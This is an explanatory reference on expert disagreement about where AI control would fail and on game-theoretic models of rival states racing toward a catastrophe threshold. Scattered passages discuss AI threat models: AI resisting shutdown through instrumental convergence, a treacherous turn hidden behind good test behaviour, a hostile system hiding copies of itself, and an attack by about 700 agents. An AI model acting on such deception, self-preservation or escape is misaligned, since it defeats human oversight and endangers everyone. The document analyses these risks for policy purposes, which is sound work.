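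Some surveys come closer to answering this question. Field asked whether drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in "sufficiently advanced" AI, and 51 per cent agreed, but the statement did not specify how advanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a defined capability. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. According to a Bloomberg article on the Greek site Insider.gr, the institute also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Even together, a date for a capability and a probability of disaster do not show the capability level at which control would fail.

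Field and colleagues came closest to asking experts at what capability level control would fail, but their interviews were about self-sustaining progress rather than loss of control. Only 25 of the 182 people they approached took part, and the sample was not random. So there is almost no data on how widely experts disagree about the danger threshold itself. This also limits models of the race. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe on surveys about AI in general, then apply it to a race for superintelligence.

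### Why the disagreement persists

Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will behave like a tool or like an agent with aims of its own. Field found that survey respondents' beliefs clustered around these two views. Agreement that people can always switch off badly behaved AI averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Respondents who worried least also knew least about ideas from safety research. About 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would favour avoiding shutdown.

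The survey does not establish that sceptics are merely uninformed. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, about ten people, and most came from one fellowship programme.

Working environments reinforce the disagreement. In Field and colleagues' interviews, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. One academic said that raising it could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Companies also have investors to impress, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress, so neither group is impartial.

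Differing definitions add to the confusion. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The questions sound similar, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. If wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, experts who expect control to fail at "AGI" may have very different systems in mind.

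Finally, the only decisive test would be to build a system beyond the proposed threshold. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and she thinks the extinction argument is not. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that researchers had described only in broad terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. But the claim that control would hold has the same problem, since good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a treacherous turn.

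### Evidence short of the threshold

Experts do change their minds without a catastrophe. Christiano, who long expected gradual progress, said in September 2026 that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey two years earlier, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

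An early-warning signal that narrows the estimate of where a threshold lies before anyone crosses it would be more useful than a change in mood. The obvious one to watch is the share of AI research that runs without people, but it has to be interpreted carefully. If automated work took no time and the rest continued at human speed, the greatest possible speed-up would be 1 / (1 − s), where s is the automated share.

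| Share of research automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

On this simplified reckoning, Anthropic's 26 per cent could not have sped up its research by much more than a third. Steady progress today is therefore weak evidence of what full automation would do. Measuring whether the last tasks, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, stay hard to automate while the others are automated would test the optimists' view against the sceptics'.

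Outsiders cannot yet check this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that new transparency laws do not focus on such research. Hinton and his co-authors want auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how companies divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

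The Singapore Consensus recommends estimating how often the most promising control methods succeed. If a method's success rate fell steadily as models improved, researchers could project roughly where it would stop working. A sudden jump in ability would make the projection unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models becoming sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

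A better survey would cost less than any of this. It could describe several levels of capability in concrete terms, ask experts how likely control is to fail at each, and ask separately when they expect each level to arrive. The answers would still be guesses about systems nobody has built, but they would show whether the experts who now say 10 per cent are worried about the same kind of system.

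## If the danger threshold were known, how close would rival states go?

Experts cannot say how capable AI would have to become before control failed. If they could, and both rival governments accepted the answer, each state would have reason to develop AI right up to that level and stop there.

### A race to a known threshold

A small model shows why. It is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Two states each choose a capability step x, from 0 (stay put) to 1 (go as far as possible). The danger threshold is T. If the larger of the two steps exceeds T, people lose control and both states get 0. Otherwise each state gets

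1 + g·x + w·(own step − rival's step)

The 1 is the value of surviving, g is the direct benefit of more capable AI (such as better medicine), and w is the value of being ahead. Similarly, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That definition doesn't include catastrophe, so under it a state has no reason to stop at any level of capability.

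With T = 0.5, g = 0.5 and w = 1, a state's payoffs are as follows.

| Own step | Rival at 0 | Rival at 0.4 | Rival at 0.5 | Rival at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra 0.1 of capability earns a state 0.15 up to the threshold, but just beyond it the state loses everything. A step of exactly 0.5, which reaches the threshold, is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other or guess its plans. Both go to 0.5, and each gets 1.25.

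Neither state ends up ahead, so the value of being ahead cancels out. The race also leaves them no worse off than an agreement would, since stopping together at 0.4 would give each only 1.2. This assumes that both states can reach the threshold. If w were 3, a state stuck at 0 while its rival was at 0.5 would get −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both were ruined.

If rival states know the threshold, the danger comes only from error. Suppose each state can miss its target by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every miss in that range equally likely. If both aim exactly at the threshold of 0.5, each overshoots half the time, and at least one of them crosses three times in four. A state that aims at 0.45 cannot cross by accident, and the lower target lowers its payoff by only about 0.075. Each state does better with that margin whatever its rival does, so both would adopt it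 without an agreement. This works only because they know the threshold and the size of their own errors. A state that did not know the threshold could not tell how much margin was enough.

### The most capable system sets the risk

The model assumes that the most capable system determines the risk for everyone. With a threshold of 0.5, a state that stops at 0.3 is still ruined if its rival goes to 0.6. Stopping early also doesn't raise the rival's safe limit, which is 0.5 either way.

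If the danger depended on the sum of the two steps, the states would have to bargain over how to divide a safe total. For example, if disaster struck when the sum exceeded 1, a state that held back to 0.3 would let its rival go safely to 0.7. When only the larger step matters, the states have nothing to divide, and adding a third state would not move the threshold but would add another source of error. If three states all aimed at exactly 0.5, with the errors described above, at least one would cross the threshold seven times in eight.

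The assumption fits a system that escapes and then outmatches everyone, since one such system is enough. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because that depends on how much of society's work AI does in total. The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case, because it took about 700 agents acting together. If the assumption holds and the two states estimate the threshold differently, the state with the higher estimate determines the risk for both.

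### Racing past a known threshold

Most published models of the AI race contain no threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents one that does. Fudenberg and Koh built it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace its development. They asked whether firms that care only about profit could do so without government intervention, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

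In one model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's AI improves at full speed. While the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk at once, because the AI already built stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

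In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, tied firms below the threshold race up to it and then advance only as fast as it rises. As in the illustrative model, nobody stops early. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, crossing the threshold might cause disaster but isn't certain to, so racing straight past it can also be an equilibrium. Of the two patterns, only racing holds when the risk is low, either can hold when it is intermediate, and only pacing holds when it is high.

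Their formulas can be used to compare pacing with racing. Suppose the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year when both race, and the threshold rises at half the firms' full speed. Pacing along the threshold is then worth about 14 times a year's profit. Racing for ever is worth the same if the risk above the threshold is a constant 3 per cent a year, and half as much if the risk is 10 per cent.

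Racing can survive at intermediate risk because a firm that pauses alone does not make itself safer while an equally capable rival continues. Racing fails at high risk because a firm with a clear lead sets the risk by itself and would rather wait for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety favours pacing, but that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm whose internal systems stay hidden until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

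### Races without a threshold

Other models concern how carefully rivals develop AI, not how far they go. The earliest influential one is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

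A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium when no team knows any team's capability, when each knows only its own, and when all know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

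| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes these races more dangerous because it gives teams a reason to take risks. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the two-team race with no information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut. But it also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so even at an enmity of 1 the cut gives the team no net benefit.

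Knowing the danger threshold lets a state judge where to stop, whereas knowing a rival's strength helps it judge how much it has to risk to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such stopping point because the danger in it comes from cutting safety, not from capability.

Roussel and colleagues reduce the choice to racing, which they assume carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pausing, which carries none. The model's "cost thresholds" are the levels of harm, not of AI capability, at which a state changes its choice. These thresholds divide the possibilities into four strategic worlds.

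- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, both will pause if each expects the other to, and both will race otherwise.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these boundaries. Cost is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely.

| Conditions | Mutual pause can hold above | Each state pauses even if its rival races above |
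|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, capability largely decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the states are in Preemption at costs below 1.6, in Trust at costs between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony at higher costs. Subversion occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. With a lead of 0.2 on their scale and the other conditions of the top row unchanged, it occurs at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6.

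The model's assumptions favour pausing, since a paused state can still win the race and its AI is perfectly safe if it does. When one of two equal states pauses under the conditions of the top row, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, so its pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, that small reduction justifies pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues concede that the losing state might still build its own superintelligence. If it did so carelessly, it would still endanger everyone, and pausing alone would achieve less.

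Katzke and Futerman treat building superintelligence as a yes-or-no choice, so their trust dilemma begins roughly where the illustrative model ends, with two states deciding whether to go past the dangerous point. They do not object in principle to a state seeking a general technological lead below that point. They also expect dangers other than loss of control, since a rival might attack the project before it is finished, and the people controlling the project might seize power at home. These dangers are a large part of why they think a state would not want superintelligence even if its rival abstained.

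Two RAND studies reach more guarded conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI and that accelerating development makes AGI riskier. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, but the countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

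### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleakest conclusion, that the size of a disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. The payoffs show why. The state that deploys first is the leader, and in the simplest case the follower gets no share of the prize. With π as the chance that the AGI is safe, V the prize, D the harm from a disaster and I the cost of the project, the payoffs are

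Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same expected harm, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The comparison then depends only on whether πV is greater than I.

Suppose π, the probability of avoiding disaster, is 0.85, the project costs 1, the prize is worth 5 and a disaster would cost each state 100. A state that deploys expects to lose 11.75, while a state that follows expects to lose 15, so deploying is the better choice even though both states would be at 0 if nobody deployed. A state will deploy first for any prize above about 1.2, but it can expect to come out ahead only if the prize is above about 18.8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range between these values the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this range. If a disaster cost 1,000, the lower limit would stay at 1.2 and the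 upper limit would rise to about 178.

The result is worse if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a government thinks its own AGI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, deploying first lowers its expected harm by 10 when a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and by more when the disaster would be worse. So the governments that fear a catastrophe most may be the most eager to deploy first. For the same reason, a limited accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

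### Why the models disagree about restraint

The bleak result leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. The paper justifies this by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state should treat its rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues instead model a choice made before the race begins.

A small change to the illustrative model produces both conclusions. Suppose crossing the threshold causes a disaster with probability p rather than with certainty, and going further adds no risk. A state that crosses alone will then go all the way to 1.

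| | Stop at the threshold | Cross and go to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stops at the threshold | 1.25 | 2 × (1 − p) |
| Rival goes to 1 | 0.75 × (1 − p) | 1.5 × (1 − p) |

If the rival stops, crossing is better than stopping only when p is below 0.375. Above that level a state should stop, as Katzke and Futerman recommend. If the rival crosses, crossing too is twice as good as stopping for any p below 1, because the risk is the same either way. This is the argument behind the suicide region. When p is 0.5, for example, both arguments are correct, and a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

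The models also differ over whether a state's own caution protects it when its rival is careless. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, the risk depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful state that might win makes everyone safer. In the table above, and in the basic version of the suicide region, one state's caution makes no difference once its rival goes ahead. This is why making the catastrophe worse eventually leads a state to pause alone in Roussel's model but never in the suicide region.

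Despite these differences, rivals in most of the models restrain themselves more easily when winning matters less. Lower enmity reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier in Roussel and colleagues' model. In the suicide region, splitting the prize equally would remove the reason to deploy first. If the states in the table above placed no value on being ahead, a risk of about 0.17 would be enough to make a state stop when its rival does.

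The remaining question is whether a state should expect its rival to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they find that certainty unrealistic. They argue that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, since racing can convince the rival that it has no alternative but to race too. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if neither races. After arguing that winning is unlikely to bring complete dominance, they reduce the 4 to 3, so racing alone is no better than mutual restraint.

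That change is smaller than it looks, because in the revised table a state gets 1 for racing against a racing rival and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The case for restraint also depends on the benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, which would make mutual restraint worth more than racing while the rival holds back.

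A state's expectations about its rival matter less as p approaches 1. When p is 0.99, a state whose rival has crossed gets 0.015 if it crosses too and 0.0075 if it stops, so it gains almost nothing by following. If it crosses alone, it loses nearly all of its 1.25.

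## How does racing change when nobody knows where the threshold lies?

Rival states that know where the danger threshold lies can race up to it and stop, so the only danger is crossing it by accident. If they don't know, they have no obvious place to stop. Each step forward carries some chance of disaster, and each state has to decide how much risk to accept for a lead.

### A threshold that could lie anywhere

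Suppose the two states in the illustrative model know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the larger step is 0.3, there is a 30 per cent chance that the threshold lies below it, so the larger step is also the chance of disaster. A state that goes to x, level with or ahead of a rival at y, expects

(1 − x) × (1 + g·x + w·(x − y))

The first bracket is the chance of survival, and the second is the payoff if both survive.

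If the states chose together, they would take the same step x and each expect a payoff of (1 − x)(1 + g·x). With g = 0.5, this payoff is 1 if both stay at 0 and 0.84 if both go to 0.25, and it keeps falling as they go further. The best joint choice is therefore to take no step. A step would be worth taking only if g were above 1, meaning that the benefits of going the whole way would more than double the value of surviving.

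A state choosing for itself can gain by moving ahead. If w = 1 and the rival stays at 0, a state that steps alone to one-sixth expects 1.04 instead of 1. It accepts a 17 per cent chance of ruining both states for a 4 per cent gain in its expected payoff. The rival's expected payoff falls to 0.69, and its best reply is to plan for 0.22. The first state would then plan for 0.24, and the plans would converge on 0.25.

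The reason they stop there is that a small extra advance has a gain and a cost. It adds g + w per unit to the state's payoff, which the state collects only if it survives. It also raises the chance of losing everything the state has, which is 1 + g·x when the two are level. Neither state wants to go further once the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

(1 − x)(g + w) = 1 + g·x, which gives x = (g + w − 1) / (2g + w)

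| Value of being ahead (w), with g = 0.5 | Lowest step at which neither goes further | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.41 |

The value of being ahead cancels out here too, but its size determines how much risk the states accept. When they knew the threshold was at 0.5, the same two states with w = 1 each got 1.25 and ran no risk.

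The steps in the table are only the lowest of many equilibria. Suppose w = 1 and each state expects the other to go to 0.6. Going beyond 0.6 would add more risk than it is worth. Falling back to 0.4 would leave the chance of disaster at 60 per cent because of the rival's step, and the state that fell back would lose ground and get less benefit from its AI. Both therefore go to 0.6, and the same reasoning holds for every common step from 0.25 upwards. An agreement to come down from 0.6 to 0.25 would hold without enforcement, since neither state would gain by breaking it, but an agreement to come down from 0.25 to 0 would need enforcement.

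Rivals could stop safely without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. Suppose research narrowed the possible range around 0.5. With w = 1, both states could stop at the bottom of the range, at no risk, if it ran from about 0.14 to 0.86 or was narrower. With w = 2, the range would have to be about 0.27 to 0.73 or narrower. A narrow range deters states from entering it because the risk rises quickly inside. In a range 0.2 wide, every 0.01 of progress adds five percentage points of risk. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a comparable dividing line in laboratory games.

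### Why rivals might push forward once or not at all

The states above choose only once, but real rivals can pause, see what has happened and choose again. Diekert's *Threatening thresholds?* (2017) studies that case with a shared natural resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that rain refills every year. If the users together take too much in any one year, saltwater permanently ruins the reservoir, but nobody knows how much is too much. Everyone knows that the past level of use is safe because it has done no harm. Each year, each user can take an equal share of that safe amount or take more.

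Diekert assumes that the users are identical, hold the same beliefs and value future water less than present water. In the model, crossing the threshold by a little is as disastrous as crossing it by a lot, and the danger of each further unit never falls as use rises. Most importantly, users learn only whether they have crossed. If they survive an increase, they know that the new level is safe but not how close they came to the threshold.

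Under these assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which the users increase their take once, at the start, or never. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and 0.2 is known to be safe, going straight to 0.6 succeeds half the time. Going to 0.4 first succeeds three times in four, and going on from there to 0.6 succeeds two times in three, so the overall chance is again one half. Stopping at 0.4 doesn't reduce the risk and only delays the benefit. In a 2015 draft, Diekert compared the users to people walking towards a cliff when it is "pitch-dark". Users who stay put have no reason to move later, because they learn nothing while they wait.

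How far users push depends on how much they already have. In Diekert's worked example, each extra unit of water is worth less than the last. If next year's water is worth 80 per cent as much as this year's, his formulas give the following results for two users.

| Level known to be safe | Where two rivals go | Chance of disaster | Where they would go if they chose jointly | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
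| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 33% | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 14% | 0.39 | 6% |
| 0.45 | Stay put | 0% | Stay put | 0% |

Two rivals can settle on going no further once the safe level reaches about 0.43, because by then they have too much to lose. Ten rivals would need a safe level of about 0.64, because each gets the full benefit of whatever it gains by going further but bears only part of the resulting risk.

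There is always a second equilibrium in which everyone grabs everything at once, because restraint saves nothing if the others are about to ruin the reservoir. But in Diekert's example with ten users, a user should still be cautious over a wide range of safe levels, even if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others will grab everything.

### How well this fits AI

As in Diekert's model, states in a race can have reason to stay put. In the illustrative model, two states that have reached 0.25 and survived have no reason to go further when w = 1, but when w = 2 they stop only at 0.5. A pause is therefore easier to sustain when existing AI is valuable and a lead is worth little. Diekert's users care only about how much water they get, not about getting more than their rivals, so his result probably overstates how readily states would stop.

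In Diekert's model, the danger to the reservoir depends on total use, whereas in the illustrative model it depends only on the larger step. That is why the illustrative model has a range of equilibria, most of them worse than the lowest, while Diekert's has a single cautious one.

Limited computing power and research time prevent AI developers from advancing in one large step. Diekert finds that such limits lead to several smaller steps and a more cautious plan overall. If two users starting at 0.2 could increase their total take by at most 0.1 a year, they would stop at about 0.43 instead of 0.47. Each safe step leaves them with more to lose, so they want the next one to be smaller. But he warns that when the temptation to grab grows over time and users are unsure of each other, each has a strong incentive to move first.

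The assumption that nobody can detect the threshold before crossing it is harder to judge. Developers test models between generations, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a good deal of evidence about how control can fail. If such evidence narrowed the range of possible thresholds, it could make restraint easier. A system that behaves well until it can overcome human control would give no such evidence, so Diekert's assumption is reasonable for that kind of failure. He left open whether a threshold would still restrain people who could learn its location without crossing it.

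The assumption that danger never falls as people advance is doubtful for AI. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the threshold lies in the first tenth of the scale, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The government refuses to enter the first tenth because of that risk. If a rival crosses it safely, the next tenth carries a risk of only 11 per cent, and the cautious government may now join the race. Warnings that prove premature can therefore encourage further steps, even when the remaining danger is large.

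### Disasters that arrive late

In Diekert's main model, people find out immediately whether they have crossed the threshold. Loss of control over AI may take longer to notice, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest.

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who may already have triggered a disaster without knowing it. The disaster comes at a random delay after the planner crosses a threshold, and the planner sees only the disaster. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, where the first crack is the trigger and the skater can still turn back before the ice gives way.

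They call the probability that past steps have already triggered a disaster the legacy of the past. It equals

1 − (1 − F) / p

where F is the original chance that the threshold lay below the highest level reached, and p is the original chance of surviving until now. Suppose a state takes a single step with a 25 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold. The legacy then falls as quiet years go by, at a rate that depends on the average delay.

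| Years without disaster | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 5 years | Average delay of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 21% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 4% | 17% |

If disaster can come long after a state crosses the threshold, surviving for a few years is only weak evidence that the state hasn't crossed it. How fast a state advanced also matters. If two states have equally capable AI, the one that reached that level last year has more to fear than the one that reached it ten years ago.

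Liski and Salanié find that a large legacy can justify opposite policies. If retreating would barely reduce the damage from a disaster, the planner should push further and enjoy the benefits while they last, a policy they call fatalism. If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, the planner should pull back, wait for the legacy to shrink and then advance again. In their pandemic example, the planner imposes a strict early lockdown and later lets infections rise. Diekert argued that a delay would not change his once-or-never result. But in his main model a disaster is equally bad whatever people do beforehand, so users gain nothing by retreating.

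If the danger is that society has handed over too much to machines, taking some functions back would limit the harm, which favours caution. If a hostile AI system has already hidden copies of itself, slowing down might achieve little, and a fatalistic government might press on. Liski and Salanié assume that time without a catastrophe is evidence of safety. But a system waiting until it was strong enough would act only once its capability had grown, however many years that took. If development paused, it would do nothing, and nobody would learn from that whether it was safe.

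Their planner has no rival. In a race, a delay before disaster makes things worse, because states can enjoy a lead in the meantime. If the two states in the illustrative model kept a quarter of their payoff even when disaster followed, the lowest equilibrium with w = 1 would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. This would double the chance of eventual disaster, although taking no step would still be best for the two states together.

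Danger can also lag behind its cause. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2019), a Swedish research institute, most economic models assume either that catastrophe is inevitable or that the risk responds instantly to what people do. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) instead models a risk that responds with a delay. What people control, such as emissions, slowly changes something else, such as temperature, and catastrophe comes when that second quantity passes an unknown point. Stopping the activity therefore does not immediately stop the danger from growing. In this model, the probability that catastrophe ever happens can be anything from 0 to 1 and can depend on the path taken.

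Society's dependence on AI may keep growing after developers stop improving it, because companies and armies would go on adopting existing systems for years. A cap on capability could therefore hold while dependence rose towards the point at which people could no longer take back control. Rivals who agreed on such a cap would also need to monitor how widely each of them used AI.

Crossing the threshold might also make a catastrophe more likely without causing one immediately. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies an unknown tipping point of this kind. Each period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the tipping point has not been crossed, because luck could delay a catastrophe for a long time after the crossing. A developer with a dangerous system might likewise have several uneventful years and take them as proof of good engineering.

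### Not knowing how strong the rival is

States are also uncertain about each other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a parameter called decisiveness, m, rises. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20.

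Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which two states know neither side's capability, each state knows only its own, or both states know both. The race is always at least as safe when neither capability is known as when each state knows only its own. Learning the rival's capability as well can help or harm, because states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are nearly level cut safety to win. In the simulated case, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Luck matters more when m is low, so cutting safety helps a state little, even against a close rival.

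Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged with false boasts. The United States rushed to build its own, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, accurate information sped up the race. The satellite's launch in 1957 showed that the two countries were close, which pushed Washington to accelerate a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the model only loosely, because the danger in the model is an accident with the new technology, while the main result of the missile race was a larger number of missiles.

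For AI, the result depends on how decisive governments think the race is. A government that expects more computing power to reliably produce better models will treat a small lead as valuable, so news that its rival is close behind could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk for this reason. They also found that the danger grows if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as they could with AI, because each state's own caution then protects it from only part of the risk. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader.

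In the Emery-Xu model, states choose exactly how safe their technology will be, which no AI developer can do. The paper notes that a cautious state unsure whether safety research works would invest less in it, making the race more dangerous.

When nobody knows where the threshold lies, a mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to raise the risk. Suppose two states in the illustrative model could settle at 0.25, but one wrongly believes the other is heading for 0.4. Its best reply is to go to 0.4 as well, because it believes the risk is already that high and it would gain nothing by falling behind. The chance of disaster rises from 25 to 40 per cent, although the rival never planned to go beyond 0.25.

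## Do people hold back from a catastrophe threshold they cannot locate?

Economists and psychologists have studied this question in games played for small sums of money, since nobody can run an experiment on rival states approaching superintelligence. In most of these games, every member of a group suffers a loss unless they jointly pay enough to prevent it, and the threshold is the amount required. Most groups prevent the loss when they know the threshold. When it could lie anywhere in a wide range, they usually pay too little to be safe, though more than purely self-interested players would.

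### Ten students and a spinning wheel

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game that 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the students did not know that.

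Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everybody knows it. If each student buys 15, each finishes with €32.50. A student who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each finishes with €22.75, because the group misses the threshold. A student therefore earns more by buying 15 as long as the others do too, which makes this a coordination game.

When the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picks it after everyone has paid, the group does best by buying 200 chips, which leaves each member with €30. But if nine students buy 20 chips each, the tenth does better by buying only the ten cheap ones. The group then has 190 chips and a 10 per cent chance of the loss, and the tenth student can expect €38. Every student has the same incentive, and if all ten act on it, the group has 100 chips, the loss is certain and each finishes with €20. Even the cheap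 chips then lose money, since each costs the buyer ten cents and returns five. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested players would buy nothing.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | None | 77.2 |
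| Both threshold and loss uncertain | None | 79.9 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each group bought far fewer chips than he or she had promised. When the threshold was unknown, all 20 groups suffered the loss. It was certain for 16 of them and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four, which lost when the wheel was spun.

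Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, because buying 15 chips cost a student only €5.25 after the return on them, while the smallest possible loss was €10. The result probably would not hold if some players thought the catastrophe might cost them less than preventing it. Governments could disagree about whether losing control of AI would mean extinction or merely great damage and still all want to avoid it, but a government that expected only minor damage might not.

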